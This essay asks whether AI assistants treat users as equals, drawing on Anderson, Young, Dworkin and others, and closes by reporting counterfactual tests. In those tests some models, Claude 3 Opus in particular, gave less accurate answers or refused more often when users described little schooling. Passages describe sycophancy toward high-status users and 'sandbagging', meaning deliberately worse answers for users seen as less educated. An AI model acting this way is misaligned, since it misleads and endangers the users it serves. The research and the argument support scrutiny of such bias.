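# Should AI assistants treat users as equals regardless of perceived status?

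## What does it mean to treat someone as an equal?

The answers that AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude give can depend on who seems to be asking. Suppose two people take warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, and both want to know whether they can add ibuprofen for a sore back. One writes like a professional and asks about "concurrent use". The other mentions leaving school at sixteen and asks if it's OK to take both. The first person gets an explanation of why the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, the name of a painkiller that doctors usually prefer, and the warning signs to watch for. The second gets two cheerful sentences and a suggestion to talk to a doctor.

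This case is made up, but experimenters have found gaps of the same kind in real models. Does the second person have a complaint, and if so, about what? The facts about warfarin are the same for both people, but most political philosophers who write about equality would want to know more before concluding that everyone should get the same reply.

### What an assistant has to go on

Each of these products runs on an assistant model, which is a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next) further trained to answer and carry out users' requests in conversation. In a text chat the model can't see the user. It has only identity cues, meaning anything in the conversation or in stored data that signals who the user is. Users supply some cues on purpose, as when they state their background ("I'm a nurse"). Many assistants also keep a memory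 of earlier chats, so a remark about a job in March can affect an answer in June. The account usually has a name on it, and names hint at gender, ethnicity and religion. Users also can't avoid giving cues through their writing style, because every message shows their spelling, vocabulary and dialect. Together these cues give the user a perceived status, the social position that the model infers or is told.

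An AI assistant may respond to a user's perceived status by changing how accurate and complete its answer is, how readily it agrees with what the user already believes, and how warm, formal or simple its reply is. Any of these can change without the others. A reply can contain every relevant fact and still be condescending, that is, address the user as less able to understand or decide than other users, without good reason.

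Much of an assistant's behaviour comes from post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. In one common version, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. Developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then adjust the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The scores therefore reflect whatever the raters liked, for good reasons or bad. People tend to like hearing that they are right, and this is one source of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of truth or good advice. Sycophancy matters for equality because models may not be equally sycophantic to everyone. For example, a model might give in faster to someone who claims to have a doctorate.

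To find out whether an identity cue affects a model's answers, researchers run a counterfactual test, in which they repeat one request and change only the cue. For example, they could ask the warfarin question many times after "I am a pharmacist" and many times after "I left school at sixteen". They repeat each version because a model's answers vary from run to run. If the two sets of answers differ on average, the cue is responsible, because nothing else changed. (The two people above would not make a clean test, because their wording differs as well as their background.) The test doesn't show which differences wrong anyone.

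### Equal shares, and Anderson's case against them

The most familiar idea of equality is distributive, meaning that people are equal when they have equal shares of some good. Academic work on equality after John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) mostly used this idea, and much of the debate was about which good to equalise. Candidates included money, welfare, resources and capabilities (people's real freedoms to do and be things they value).

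Luck egalitarians think responsibility matters to equality. They hold that society should make up for brute luck, which nobody chose, but not for the results of option luck, the gambles people knowingly took. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) gives an example about landowners. If moths wreck one grower's apples while the neighbour's orchard thrives, the unlucky grower has a claim to compensation, but someone who used the land for a swimming pool and floats in it all day does not.

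On a distributive reading, the good being distributed in the warfarin case is sound medical information, and one user got less of it than another. This reading explains much of what went wrong.

In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued that egalitarian philosophers were worrying about beach bums and people with expensive hobbies while neglecting the victims of racism, caste and slavery. Her main charge was that luck egalitarianism fails to express equal respect and concern for everyone. She argued that it abandons people whose troubles are their own fault, and helps the rest on the grounds that they are inferior in talent or fortune, which expresses contemptuous pity. To tell the two groups apart, she added, the state has to pry into how people have used their freedom. Anderson compared this to the old Poor Laws, under which people could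 get aid only by accepting a lower status.

Her own view, which she called democratic equality, is that equality aims "to end oppression, which by definition is socially imposed", and to create a community whose members stand in relations of equality to one another. It is the best-known version of relational egalitarianism, which holds that equality means people relating as equals, without domination or social hierarchy. On her account, two people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the other could accept, and both take it for granted that they will consult and recognise each other.

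She argued that people stand as equals in discussion when they have a right to take part, others listen respectfully and respond, and they never have to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing. A footnote allows for excluding cranks and liars, but only on demonstrated grounds. Everyone starts with the benefit of the doubt, and anyone excluded must have a fair chance to win back a place. By that standard, leaving school at sixteen is not a reason to exclude someone.

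Shares still matter to Anderson, as means to equal relations or parts of them. People have a claim to whatever capabilities they need to escape oppression and to function as equal citizens. That claim doesn't extend to card lessons, because being bad at cards doesn't make a person oppressed. But Anderson counts knowledge of one's circumstances and options among the basic conditions of human agency, and that surely includes knowing whether two drugs are dangerous together. She also insists that equal citizenship applies well beyond voting, in shops, hospitals, libraries, the Internet and any business that sells to the general public. A group that faces discrimination there has second-class citizenship even if its political rights are intact. Commercial assistants fit rather well among these services, though whether a model can itself be party to an equal or unequal relation is a further question.

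### Hierarchy and oppression

If equality means the absence of hierarchy, then what it requires depends on what counts as a hierarchy. Anderson (2024), in *Challenges to Creating an Egalitarian Society*, defines social hierarchy as durable inequality between groups that laws, norms and habits keep in place. She distinguishes three types, though her labels for them have changed over the years. emptywheel's *Freedom and Equality* (2019), a blog series on her work, lists earlier labels as command, standing and esteem.

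In a hierarchy of command, superiors dominate inferiors. They can give orders, restrict what others do or harm them, and they don't have to answer to the people affected. A husband's powers under patriarchal marriage law are an example, even where the bride had to consent to the wedding.

A hierarchy of esteem is based on admiration and contempt, which come largely from stereotypes. Anderson cites a finding from social psychology that stereotypes differ mainly in how competent and how warm they make a group seem. When a group is stereotyped as incompetent, others deride and infantilise its members, dismiss their testimony, and feel entitled to manage their lives for them.

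A hierarchy of standing concerns whose interests count. Sellers work harder for the rich than for the poor, and police forgive the rich for things they would fine the poor for. Of the three, this one seems to me the closest fit to the warfarin case

, because the assistant gave less weight to the second user's interest in avoiding a bleed than to the first user's. Esteem is also involved if the assistant was cheerful and brief because of a guess about what a school leaver can follow. Command is harder to find in a single exchange.

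*Durable Social Hierarchies*, Anderson's short essay for the Social Science Research Council, adds two points that are relevant to software. Unequal standing can take the form of habitual neglect, and an institution can neglect a group structurally even if no individual in it discriminates, intentionally or not. So a complaint of unequal standing doesn't depend on finding prejudice or intent.

The essay also argues that egalitarians needn't care if an employer unconsciously favours an applicant for wearing the employer's favourite colour. The choice is arbitrary, but it doesn't place any social group lower. By the same reasoning, a model that gave worse answers to people who mention liking jazz would have a bug, but one that gives worse answers to people with little schooling adds to an existing social ranking.

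The political theorist Iris Marion Young mapped the same territory from the side of those at the bottom. Young (2014), in *Five Faces of Oppression*, a chapter that goes back to her 1990 book *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, argues that oppression needs no tyrant. It can come from the everyday practices of a well-intentioned liberal society, through unquestioned habits and the assumptions behind institutional rules. She found no single definition to cover every oppressed group, so she described five conditions, any one of which is enough:

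- Exploitation is a steady transfer of the results of one group's labour to the benefit of another, as when women's unpaid care frees men for work that brings them status.
- Marginalisation happens to people whom the system of labour cannot or will not use. They lose useful participation in social life, and if they depend on welfare agencies, officials decide for them what they need.
- Powerlessness is the position of people who take orders and rarely give them, and who get little chance to develop skills or use their own judgement at work.
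- Cultural imperialism makes a dominant group's experience and culture the norm, so that everyone else looks like a deviation from it.
- Violence, as a form of oppression, means living with the threat of attack simply for belonging to a group.

(Anderson's 1999 article credits Young with a slightly different list, which has status hierarchy and domination in place of powerlessness and violence.)

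Powerlessness is the face that most resembles the warfarin case. Young distinguishes professionals from everyone else, and says the powerless tend to express themselves awkwardly in official settings and "do not command respect". Professionals' advantages extend beyond work to a whole way of life, which she calls respectability, and a large part of it is that other people are prepared to listen. An assistant that responds to professional English with more care would extend that privilege to a new setting. Dialect fits more naturally under cultural imperialism, where people treat one group's way of writing as plain English and another's as a mistake.

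### Standing or power?

Relational egalitarians agree more about what they oppose than about what they want. One strand focuses on social standing. On this view, members of a society of equals respect each other, and nobody looks down on anybody. Wolff reports in *Equality and Hierarchy* that the philosopher Carina Fourie, who belongs to this strand, distinguishes hierarchies of status from hierarchies of esteem for things like intelligence or moral character. She considers such esteem acceptable as long as it leads only to admiration and praise.

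Jonathan Wolff uses an example from David Miller. John is a better doctor than Peter, so it makes sense for patients to prefer John and to defer to him about medicine. In every other respect the two are equals. Wolff worries about overspill, where people who know that John is an excellent doctor may start listening more carefully to his politics too. The same worry applies to an assistant that learns a user is a surgeon and then becomes less critical of the surgeon's views about tax.

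Like Fourie, Samuel Scheffler cares about how people regard one another, but his account of equality requires more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him with those who model equality on friendship or marriage. In their view, besides respect and the absence of domination, each party needs an equal say in shaping the relationship, and each party's interests must carry equal weight in joint decisions.

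The other main strand, which includes Philip Pettit, Niko Kolodny and Christian Schemmel, is about power. On this view, domination spoils a relationship. Someone dominates you when they have the power to interfere with you and don't have to answer for it. That power is objectionable even if its holder is kind and never uses it. Pettit's test is whether people can "look each other in the eye" without fear or deference. Some philosophers in this strand leave private relations of esteem outside the scope of justice, partly because they fear a state that polices manners. Feminists and anti-racists have long replied that much inequality survives in those private relations.

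Someone in the standing strand would check an assistant's answers for neglect and condescension. Someone in the power strand would ask who can change how the assistant treats a group of users, and whether that group can find out or object. On this second view, a company with unchecked power to make such changes is a problem even if every answer is excellent.

*Why Be a Relational Egalitarian?* (2023) combines these strands in five conditions for living as an equal: a person's social identity is not stigmatized, they receive equal respect, others are not disposed to treat their significant interests as less weighty, they are regarded as an equal, and no one dominates them. Because the third condition concerns a disposition, one poor answer proves little, but a counterfactual test can detect a stable tendency across many runs.

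### Equal treatment and treatment as an equal

This leaves open whether the two warfarin users should get the same words. The most helpful distinction comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in an essay for The New York Review of Books about a man named DeFunis. The University of Washington's law school had rejected DeFunis, but would have admitted him with the same scores if he had belonged to certain minority groups. He claimed that this violated his right to equality.

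Dworkin distinguished between a right to equal treatment and a right to treatment as an equal. Equal treatment means getting the same share of some opportunity, resource or burden, such as one vote each. Treatment as an equal means getting the same respect and concern as anyone else. He imagined having two children with the same disease, which was killing one and making the other uncomfortable, and only one dose of a drug left. Flipping a coin would give both children the same chance at the drug, but it wouldn't show them equal concern because it would give one child's discomfort as much weight as the other's death.

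Dworkin took treatment as an equal to be the basic right, and thought equal treatment followed from it only in some circumstances. DeFunis had no right to a place just because other people got places, but he did have a right to have the school consider his interests as fully and sympathetically as anyone's. This right offers limited protection, because Dworkin also allowed that a gain to the whole community can outweigh one person's loss, provided the decision-maker really took that loss into account.

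Dworkin's theory of equal resources was one of Anderson's targets in 1999, but she judged it by a test very close to his own, equal respect and concern. The two camps have much in common on this point.

The distinction allows the two answers about warfarin to differ. If the second user would struggle with the word "anticoagulant", plainer words show more concern for them than repeating the first reply. But concern for that user can't explain leaving out the bleeding risk, because someone who left school at sixteen faces the same risk and has the same need to know about it.

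### Is respect just another good to share out?

Distributive egalitarians reply that equal relations are presumably worth having because people who live with contempt, or at someone else's mercy, have less freedom, less self-respect and worse lives. But freedom and self-respect are goods, so if they are what matters, the relational view looks like a distributive view with a longer list of goods to distribute. Relational egalitarians also still have to say whether everyone should be equally free from domination or just free enough. Wolff notes that several philosophers have tried to reconcile the two camps by treating respect or status as the thing to equalise.

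Scheffler (2014), in *The Practice of Equality*, denies that the relational view is merely a variant of the distributive one, and Fourie, Schuppert and Wallimann-Helmer (2015), in *The Nature and Distinctiveness of Social Equality*, give reasons to agree. A distribution can exist where no relationship does. Derek Parfit imagined a world divided into two halves with no contact between them. If one half is far richer, the distribution is unequal, but nobody in the richer half rules or looks down on anybody in the other. Social inequality also involves attitudes and the behaviour that expresses them, which are hard to count as holdings. And equality in esteem, power and cooperation probably requires things too varied to be captured by an instruction to equalise one quantity.

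Two people who infantilise each other receive the same amount of respect, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that their relation is egalitarian. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a leading critic of relational egalitarianism, disagrees. An assistant that talked down to every user alike would pass a counterfactual test, since changing a user's perceived status would not change how it treated them. A distributive egalitarian could still object that everyone was getting too little respect, but that objection is about the amount of respect rather than how equally it is distributed.

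The encyclopedia's other example is care home staff who talk to an old person like a toddler, with threats about dessert. It argues that this is wrong even if the resident can't recognise the disrespect and isn't harmed. Users of assistants are often in a similar position, because each sees only their own answer. The school leaver doesn't know that a longer reply exists, so they can't feel insulted at not getting it.

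Still, the objection does apply to some relational egalitarians. *Why Be a Relational Egalitarian?* concedes that anyone who values equal relations only for the welfare they bring is thinking in distributive terms. It responds that people owe it to one another to live as equals, whatever the effect on their welfare. The paper admits a drawback: the more convincing this requirement is as a moral principle, the less guidance it gives on particular problems. Almost everyone would agree that a company should treat its users as equals, but that principle alone won't settle how long the answer about warfarin should be.

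## Can a person and an AI model stand in an equal or unequal relation?

Anyone who complains that an assistant failed to treat a user as an equal assumes that it could have. A sceptic can deny this. A vending machine that keeps your change hasn't looked down on you, and perhaps the user who left school at sixteen and got only two cheerful sentences about warfarin was also just using a faulty product.

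### The sceptic's argument

The argument has four steps.

1. Relational equality is a standard for continuing social relations between moral equals, meaning beings whose lives and claims count the same and who can recognise this about each other.
2. Nobody knows that an assistant model is the moral equal of the people who use it. It may also hold no attitude towards them at all, and therefore no contempt.
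3. So a user and a model don't stand in a relation that could be equal or unequal in this sense.
4. If one user gets a worse answer than another, then, the most that has gone wrong is an unequal share of a service.

The school leaver would still have grounds to complain, since a missing warning about bleeding could kill someone. But the complaint would be about the quality of the answer, not about hierarchy, contempt or domination.

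Branford (2026), in *Dehumanising Borders*, defends something close to the second and third steps. Branford argues that AI couldn't make border controls more respectful towards migrants. On Branford's account, an egalitarian relation requires the parties to acknowledge each other's claims and moral status, and an AI system has no sense of the moral world in which people make such claims. Training it to behave as if it did would only produce an imitation. It can offer reasons for a decision, but people have limited means of checking that those were the actual reasons. It also has no coherent self or lasting history to bring to the relation.

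The sceptic's arguments about memory and self-knowledge are weaker, because many assistants now keep a memory of earlier chats and people are often wrong about their own reasons too. The argument about moral recognition is harder to dismiss, and the sceptic doesn't need it to be certain, because nobody has shown the opposite.

Some philosophers object that relational egalitarianism can't deal with justice between generations, because people whose lives never overlap can't have relationships. *Relational egalitarianism is not about egalitarian relationships* (Blog of the APA, 2021) responds that relational egalitarians must either stop saying that their view is about relationships or abandon the view. If they take the first option, short contact isn't enough to exclude someone from the view, even if that person asks an assistant one question and never comes back.

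The sceptic's point about contempt also assumes that attitudes matter in their own right. On a common view, two people relate as equals only if they regard each other as equals and treat each other as equals. In *What Relational Egalitarians Should (Not) Believe*, Bengtson and Munch (2024) test the requirement about regard with an imagined man, Connor, who believes that Black people are morally inferior but whose belief never affects how he deliberates or acts. They review the main arguments for relational equality and find none that explains why Connor's belief is an injustice. They suggest that relational egalitarians could drop the requirement about regard and keep only the one about treatment.

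If they're right, a model's lack of attitudes doesn't settle much. Their argument also doesn't affect Scheffler's requirement, which concerns a standing disposition to give another person's interests equal weight. A model has dispositions, at least in the thin sense that a counterfactual test can measure. But Connor is a person, and other people can hold him to account for how he treats them. Dropping the requirement about regard doesn't show that a model can treat anyone justly or unjustly, only that its lack of contempt is a poor reason to say it can't.

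### Do users wrong themselves?

Some philosophers go further than the sceptic and think that relating to a model as an equal is a moral mistake. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that people who treat chatbots this way fail to respect themselves.

They build on the philosopher Stephen Darwall's account of second-personal respect. If someone is standing on your foot, you can demand that they move without first persuading them that the world would be better with less pain in it. In making the demand, you treat them as someone who can understand your authority to make it, so each of you recognises the other. If only one side can do this, recognition becomes submission, because you grant something authority over you and get none over it in return.

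The paper uses the example of Incitatus, the horse that Caligula, according to legend, wanted to make a consul. Senators who had to heed the horse's "advice" would have debased themselves, since a horse can't recognise a senator's standing. According to the paper, chatbots can't recognise a person's standing either, but unlike the horse, they can mislead people into thinking they do.

This doesn't rule out every use of a chatbot. Asking for the weather in Oslo is like using a cash machine. Asking which sources on the Middle East are reliable is more doubtful, because the user is relying on judgement that the authors think chatbots lack. Complaining to a company's chatbot is worse, since people who complain want a sincere acknowledgement as well as a refund, and using a companion chatbot is the most extreme case.

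The warfarin question seems to be the harmless kind, so the argument doesn't excuse the poor answer. But the argument is awkward for anyone who wants assistants to treat users as equals, because a model that addressed everybody with attentive, personal respect would encourage the behaviour that the paper condemns. On this view, a better assistant would be accurate for everyone and sound more like a reference book.

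The argument is weakest where it moves from taking advice to submitting. Someone who follows a medical handbook relies on it because it has a good record, without giving it authority over them. A user can rely on an assistant in the same way, even while typing "please" out of habit. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that a throwaway "thank you" to a toaster does no harm, but they say that pressure changes things, as when someone insists that you thank the toaster and sound as if you mean it. In that case, though, much of the fault lies with whoever insists. If a train company makes passengers argue with a chatbot before they can reach a human being, the complaint applies more naturally to the company than to the passengers or the chatbot.

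### The company behind the model

This suggests replying to the sceptic that the relevant relation is between the user and the developer. The people who run the company are clearly the moral equals of its users. But perhaps nobody there has thought about the school leaver at all, let alone with contempt.

Christian Schemmel's *Distributive and relational equality* argues that institutions are artificial agents, with attitudes that don't reduce to those of the individuals who sustain them, and that they express those attitudes in how they treat people. Schemmel borrows an example from Thomas Pogge in which a group of innocent people lacks a vital nutrient for one of five reasons. At one extreme, the law forbids them to buy foods that contain it. At the other, they have a treatable genetic defect that social institutions leave untreated. The shortfall is the same in every version, but the legal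 ban seems more unjust. Schemmel argues that this is because the ban expresses hostility, while leaving the defect untreated expresses neglect.

The example adapts quite well to a developer whose assistant gives worse medical answers to people with little schooling:

- The company instructs the model to keep answers short for these users.
- The company lets businesses that build products on its model give that instruction.
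- Nobody gives the instruction, but the company's training methods foreseeably produce the gap.
- The company's own rules forbid the gap, but it barely checks.
- The model picked up the gap from the text it learned from, and the company could close it but doesn't.

The user with the sore back loses the same information in all five cases. On Schemmel's view, what the company has expressed about that user still differs between cases, and none of them requires the model to feel anything.

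However, it's hard to say what an institution's conduct expresses. *Relational Equality and the Expressive Dimension of State Action* (Voigt, 2018) raises this problem about states, but it also applies to companies. A gap in answers might express neglect, or it might be an engineering problem that the company is working hard to solve. According to Bengtson and Munch, Schemmel considers both what the agent meant and how the people affected could reasonably understand the action. By that test, a company's responsibility grows with what it knows. A developer expresses little through a gap it had no reason to suspect, but a good deal more if it has read published tests of its own model and done nothing.

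Branford doubts that anything as vague as a system can display an attitude, and looks for the people behind it. In the border case, these are the citizens in whose name the state acts, linked to the migrant by a chain of officials and procedures. For an assistant, the chain would lead to the executives and engineers who decide what to test and fix, and perhaps to the shareholders.

Branford also explains why these people should remain open to criticism when they act through a machine. Otherwise, a feudal lord could escape criticism by leaving decisions about the serfs to the weather or a roll of the dice. This objection is strongest where a company has replaced staff with a chatbot, because the chatbot displaces an existing relation between people. It's weaker for someone who never had a pharmacist to ask at midnight and now has an AI assistant, because that person is better off than before.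 Anderson's point that businesses serving the public owe all their customers equal standing would still apply, though.

The missing information is still just as important. Floris (2023), in *Egalitarian Relations, Unequal Distributions, and Functioning Self-Respect*, uses Schemmel's own example against him. A state bans one group from buying foods with vitamin D. The ban expresses the same disrespect in every version of the example, but some of the victims can get the vitamin from natural sources and so have milder headaches. If the versions with worse headaches are more unjust, then people's shares matter too. Schemmel replies that the injustice of how people are treated doesn't reduce to the outcomes. Both can be right about the school leaver, who has one complaint about what the company's conduct expressed and another about the risk of a bleed.

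### Hierarchies among the users

A different reply also leaves the developer aside. A model might affect how people stand towards one another even if it is no more a party to social relations than a newspaper is.

Kong (2025), in *What Is the Point of Equality in Machine Learning Fairness?*, separates two kinds of harm from biased systems. Allocative harms deprive groups of opportunities or resources, for example when a system doesn't show housing adverts to racial minorities. Representational harms reinforce a group's low position through stereotypes, demeaning portrayals, erasure, or rigid categories that make social identities look natural and fixed. In exploratory work, Kong's team asked language models from large South Korean companies for a story involving an unsolved murder, a culprit, a Pakistani and a Canadian. The models consistently made the Pakistani the culprit. Such stories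 support an existing ranking of people, whether or not a Pakistani is in the conversation. Kong argues that an account of equality concerned only with how opportunities and resources are distributed can't explain why that is wrong.

The warfarin case doesn't fit this pattern neatly, because a short private answer doesn't portray anyone. It fits better with Kong's account of hierarchies of standing. Those hierarchies involve unequal benefits, but Kong thinks the underlying disregard for some groups' interests is itself a relational wrong.

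The scale of unequal treatment matters. A snobbish pharmacist affects one shop's customers, who also meet other pharmacists. Naudts (2024), in *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination*, points out that automation lets people apply a classification more uniformly and much more widely, so a system built on a history of disadvantage copies and reinforces that history. If very many people rely on the same assistant, and it gives people with little schooling less information whenever they ask about their health, rights or money, it could widen the gaps that gave them lower standing.

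Unequal relations can arise without contempt or hostility. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (Fish and Stark, 2022) presents a simple mathematical model of a hiring market in which a firm offers a candidate low wages because it believes other firms will do the same. The firm bears the candidate no ill will, and the candidate may be as skilled as the people who get better offers. The situation is stable and satisfies the standard computational definitions of fairness, including one that compares a person with a counterfactual version of themselves. The result is only a proof of possibility in a very simplified market.

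Still, whether assistants maintain hierarchies in practice is an empirical question, and Kong and Naudts argue mostly from theory and examples of other systems. Like Anderson, Kong also sets aside arbitrary errors, such as an insurance model that wrongly expects drivers of red cars to have expensive accidents. Naudts warns against calling every disadvantage "oppression" and reserves the word for groups that are already structurally worse off. So this reply covers differences by class, race or schooling, but not arbitrary ones.

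### Can there be an insult without a speaker?

Perhaps being addressed as an inferior is wrong whatever is going on inside the speaker. The best evidence is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of care home staff who infantilise a resident, which is wrong even if the resident doesn't notice. The entry adds that such treatment has documented effects on old people's health and lifespan, but its argument doesn't depend on them.

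The resident in the example is unaware of being wronged, but the staff are still people who owe the resident respect and could have spoken differently if they had thought about it. They also control the resident's dessert, and the resident can't easily move out, whereas a user who dislikes an assistant's tone can close the window. If a recorded message in a care home addressed everyone as "sweetie", the residents could fairly complain, but they would complain to whoever chose the recording.

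Alberts, Keeling and McCroskery (2024) argue in *Should agentic conversational AI change how we think about ethics?* that how a user feels treated by a system matters morally in itself, whether or not the system can intend offence. They cite earlier research in which people found even simple machines rude. Participants described self-checkouts that shamed them in public for scanning badly, and a notification that congratulated someone on a trivial achievement. They knew that the offence wasn't necessarily intended. The paper's list of harms includes condescension, such as giving unnecessary help, and flattery or pity that seems patronising.

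That explains how there can be an insult with no speaker, as long as somebody feels insulted. But the school leaver never saw the longer reply and so doesn't feel insulted. The care home resident may not notice the disrespect either, but there is a human speaker to complain about. The person at the self-checkout does notice, even though there is no speaker. Since the school leaver's case has no speaker and the school leaver notices nothing, this reply isn't enough by itself in the cases that worry egalitarians most. It works if somebody is answerable for how the assistant addresses people, which brings the question back to the company.

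### Power over users

So far the complaint has been about poor answers. Domination is a separate charge, about who has power over the user.

The model itself is unlikely to be what dominates users. The developer trains it and can retrain it, and a business that builds a product on it can add hidden instructions. Either could change how the assistant treats a group of users, and Naudts argues that without strong and enforceable consumer and data protection law, providers of online services can alter their algorithms unilaterally. Suppose a company decided to save on computing costs by giving brief answers to people who seem unlikely to pay for a subscription. Users would see only their own answers, so they could not easily find out. If they suspected something, they would still find it hard to contest a decision whose reasons they had never seen.

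Suppose instead that the company does no such thing and every user gets an excellent answer. The power strand's objection still applies, because the school leaver gets the warning about bleeding only as long as the company wishes to provide it. Like the servant of a kind master, people in that position are treated well but have no right to be. Branford reports an argument by the philosopher Sharp that having unequal power over someone already puts you in a relevant relationship with them. If so, the sceptic can't say that developers and users are strangers who merely trade with each other.

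Defenders of the companies can fairly reply that users, unlike a master's servant, can leave. Someone who dislikes one assistant can try another in a couple of minutes, often for free. A developer that treated its users badly would lose them, and this limits its power. Restaurants can change their menus at will too, and few people think they dominate diners.

This reply works well for things users can see, such as price, speed or an irritating tone, but not for hidden differences. Unlike diners, who can read the menu, the school leaver doesn't know that anything is missing and so has no reason to leave. Competition also protects the customers companies most want to keep, who may not be the ones with the least schooling. Leaving doesn't help if the rival assistants have the same gap. And some people can't choose at all, because their employer has picked the assistant or because a public authority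 makes them go through a chatbot to reach its staff. Van der Rijt and colleagues describe long waits and hard-to-find contact details that push people back to the chatbot.

The strength of the domination charge therefore depends on the user's situation. It's convincing for someone who must use a particular assistant to get benefits or medical advice. "Domination" is probably too strong a word for someone with three assistants on their phone, although the company behind each one still has power it doesn't answer for. Letting users see what an assistant has inferred about them would weaken both complaints.

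### A comparison with animals

Philosophers have started to ask whether relational equality extends to animals, which, like AI models, are doubtful parties to it. Magaña and Cass, in *Relational equality and the status of animals*, list three obstacles. Animals can't reciprocate when people treat them as equals, they don't seem to have a sense of self-worth that a low status could damage, and many philosophers deny that they are our moral equals. Magaña and Cass think it's premature to give up on the idea for these reasons. They argue that the obstacles rest on a mistaken idea of what relational justice demands, without trying to show that animals have more sophisticated minds than people suppose. Magaña (2025) concludes that some hierarchies between humans and animals may be objectionable.

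If they are right, the sceptic's first step is too strict, because a relation can be unjust without reciprocity between moral equals. But in their cases the possible victim is an animal, whereas here it is a human user with an undisputed claim to equal respect, and the party whose status is in doubt is the AI that treats the user well or badly. The second and third obstacles therefore don't apply to the user. It is still unclear whether something that may not understand respect can wrong a person by failing to show it, and the work on animals doesn't help much with that question. A dog that growls at visitors in shabby clothes does them no injustice, but an owner who trained it to do so does, and perhaps so does an owner who has noticed the habit and doesn't bother to correct it.

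### If the model is no party to the relation

If the sceptic is right about the model, it didn't despise the school leaver and owed them nothing, and calling its answer condescending describes only how the answer addresses a person, not a mind behind it. The school leaver can still complain of having less information about a serious risk. The company still owes an explanation if it knew about the gap, or could easily have found it, and didn't fix it. People with little schooling still have a grievance if a widely used assistant helps keep them at a disadvantage. And anyone who can't see how an assistant treats them, or can't avoid using it, still has reason to object to the power behind it.

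A single answer is not enough to support a complaint of disrespect. The complaints against the company, other than the one about its power, hold only if the assistant consistently treats users differently according to their perceived status.

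## Do users who say they have little education get worse answers?

Users who say they have little education sometimes get worse answers, and on one model much worse ones. The fullest evidence comes from MIT, where Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) ran a counterfactual test on OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta. Their paper, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, was first posted in 2024 and presented at the AAAI conference in January 2026. Claude 3 Opus treated users much as the assistant in the warfarin example does, while GPT-4 mostly did not.

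### How the test worked

Ethan Perez and colleagues introduced the method in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2023). They told models that the user was "very educated" or "very uneducated" and checked whether the "very uneducated" user got more false answers, a behaviour they called sandbagging. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that this work used only one set of questions, tested no publicly available model and didn't report how the models did when given no information about the user. Without that baseline, a gap could mean that the less educated user gets worse answers than normal or that the more educated user gets better ones.

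The MIT team added the baseline and varied English proficiency and country as well as education. Each prompt gave a short first-person biography, then a multiple-choice question with an instruction to pick one of the choices. The team used 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions. They ran everything four times.

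GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies. Their subjects include Dr. Sharon Williams, a Harvard-trained neuroscientist who plays the violin; Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'" and likes fishing, hunting and whittling; and Alexei, who lives in a Russian village, fixes old cars and writes broken English. For some comparisons between countries, the researchers instead adapted the biographies of real PhD students.

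### How much accuracy fell

In the first experiment, all three models were less accurate on TruthfulQA for the less educated users than when given no biography. Accuracy fell most for the user who had little schooling and was also a non-native speaker. But Jimmy differs from Dr. Williams in much more than schooling, so a second experiment is more informative. It used one pair of biographies from the US and one from Iran. Within each pair, the wording was very similar and the hobbies were identical, so education was the main difference. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

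| Model and questions | No biography | US, educated | US, less educated | Iran, educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3-8B, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
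| Llama 3-8B, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

Claude scored about two and a half points lower on each set of questions when the American user had less schooling. For the Iranian user, the drop was 11 points on TruthfulQA and more than 25 on SciQ. Claude failed to give the less-educated Iranian user the right answer to three in ten science questions, compared with fewer than one in twenty when there was no biography.

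None of GPT-4's differences in this table is statistically significant. Every biography lowered Llama's score on SciQ, and the educated American got worse answers than the less educated one. On TruthfulQA, Llama did best for the Iranian with little schooling. Llama's results don't look much like bias against less educated users, and may just come from extra text distracting a small model.

GPT-4 did slightly worse with a third set of biographies, which described men and women from the US, Iran and China. For the less educated users, its SciQ score fell from 96.2% to between 93% and 94%, a small but statistically significant drop, and Llama's fell from 88.7% to around 75%. Neither model's SciQ score fell for educated users from the same countries, and country made essentially no difference to how well the models performed for those users.

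Claude's answers varied more by country. Educated Iranians got worse answers than the baseline, a user Claude knew nothing about. But on TruthfulQA, educated Chinese users and the educated American man got better answers than the baseline, with scores of up to 82.2%.

Accuracy fell on questions about plain facts as well as on those about misconceptions. In the first experiment, the losses on SciQ, the set of plain factual questions, were weaker and clear only for Claude, but in the later experiments several of the largest falls for Claude and Llama were on SciQ. MIT News, in *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*, reports significant drops across all three models and both sets of questions, but the results were less consistent than that.

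A bigger worry is that each figure in the table, though based on thousands of answers, comes from only one invented biography. Claude scored 69.3% on SciQ for one less educated Iranian and about 80% for two others, so rewriting the biography can move the result by ten points. The results are convincing evidence that Claude did worse with these particular biographies, but much weaker evidence of how it would treat people with little schooling in general.

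### Wrong answers and withheld ones

The accuracy figures count refusals as failures, so they combine two harms that can fall unequally on users. Someone who gets a wrong answer may act on it, while someone who gets no answer at least knows to look elsewhere.

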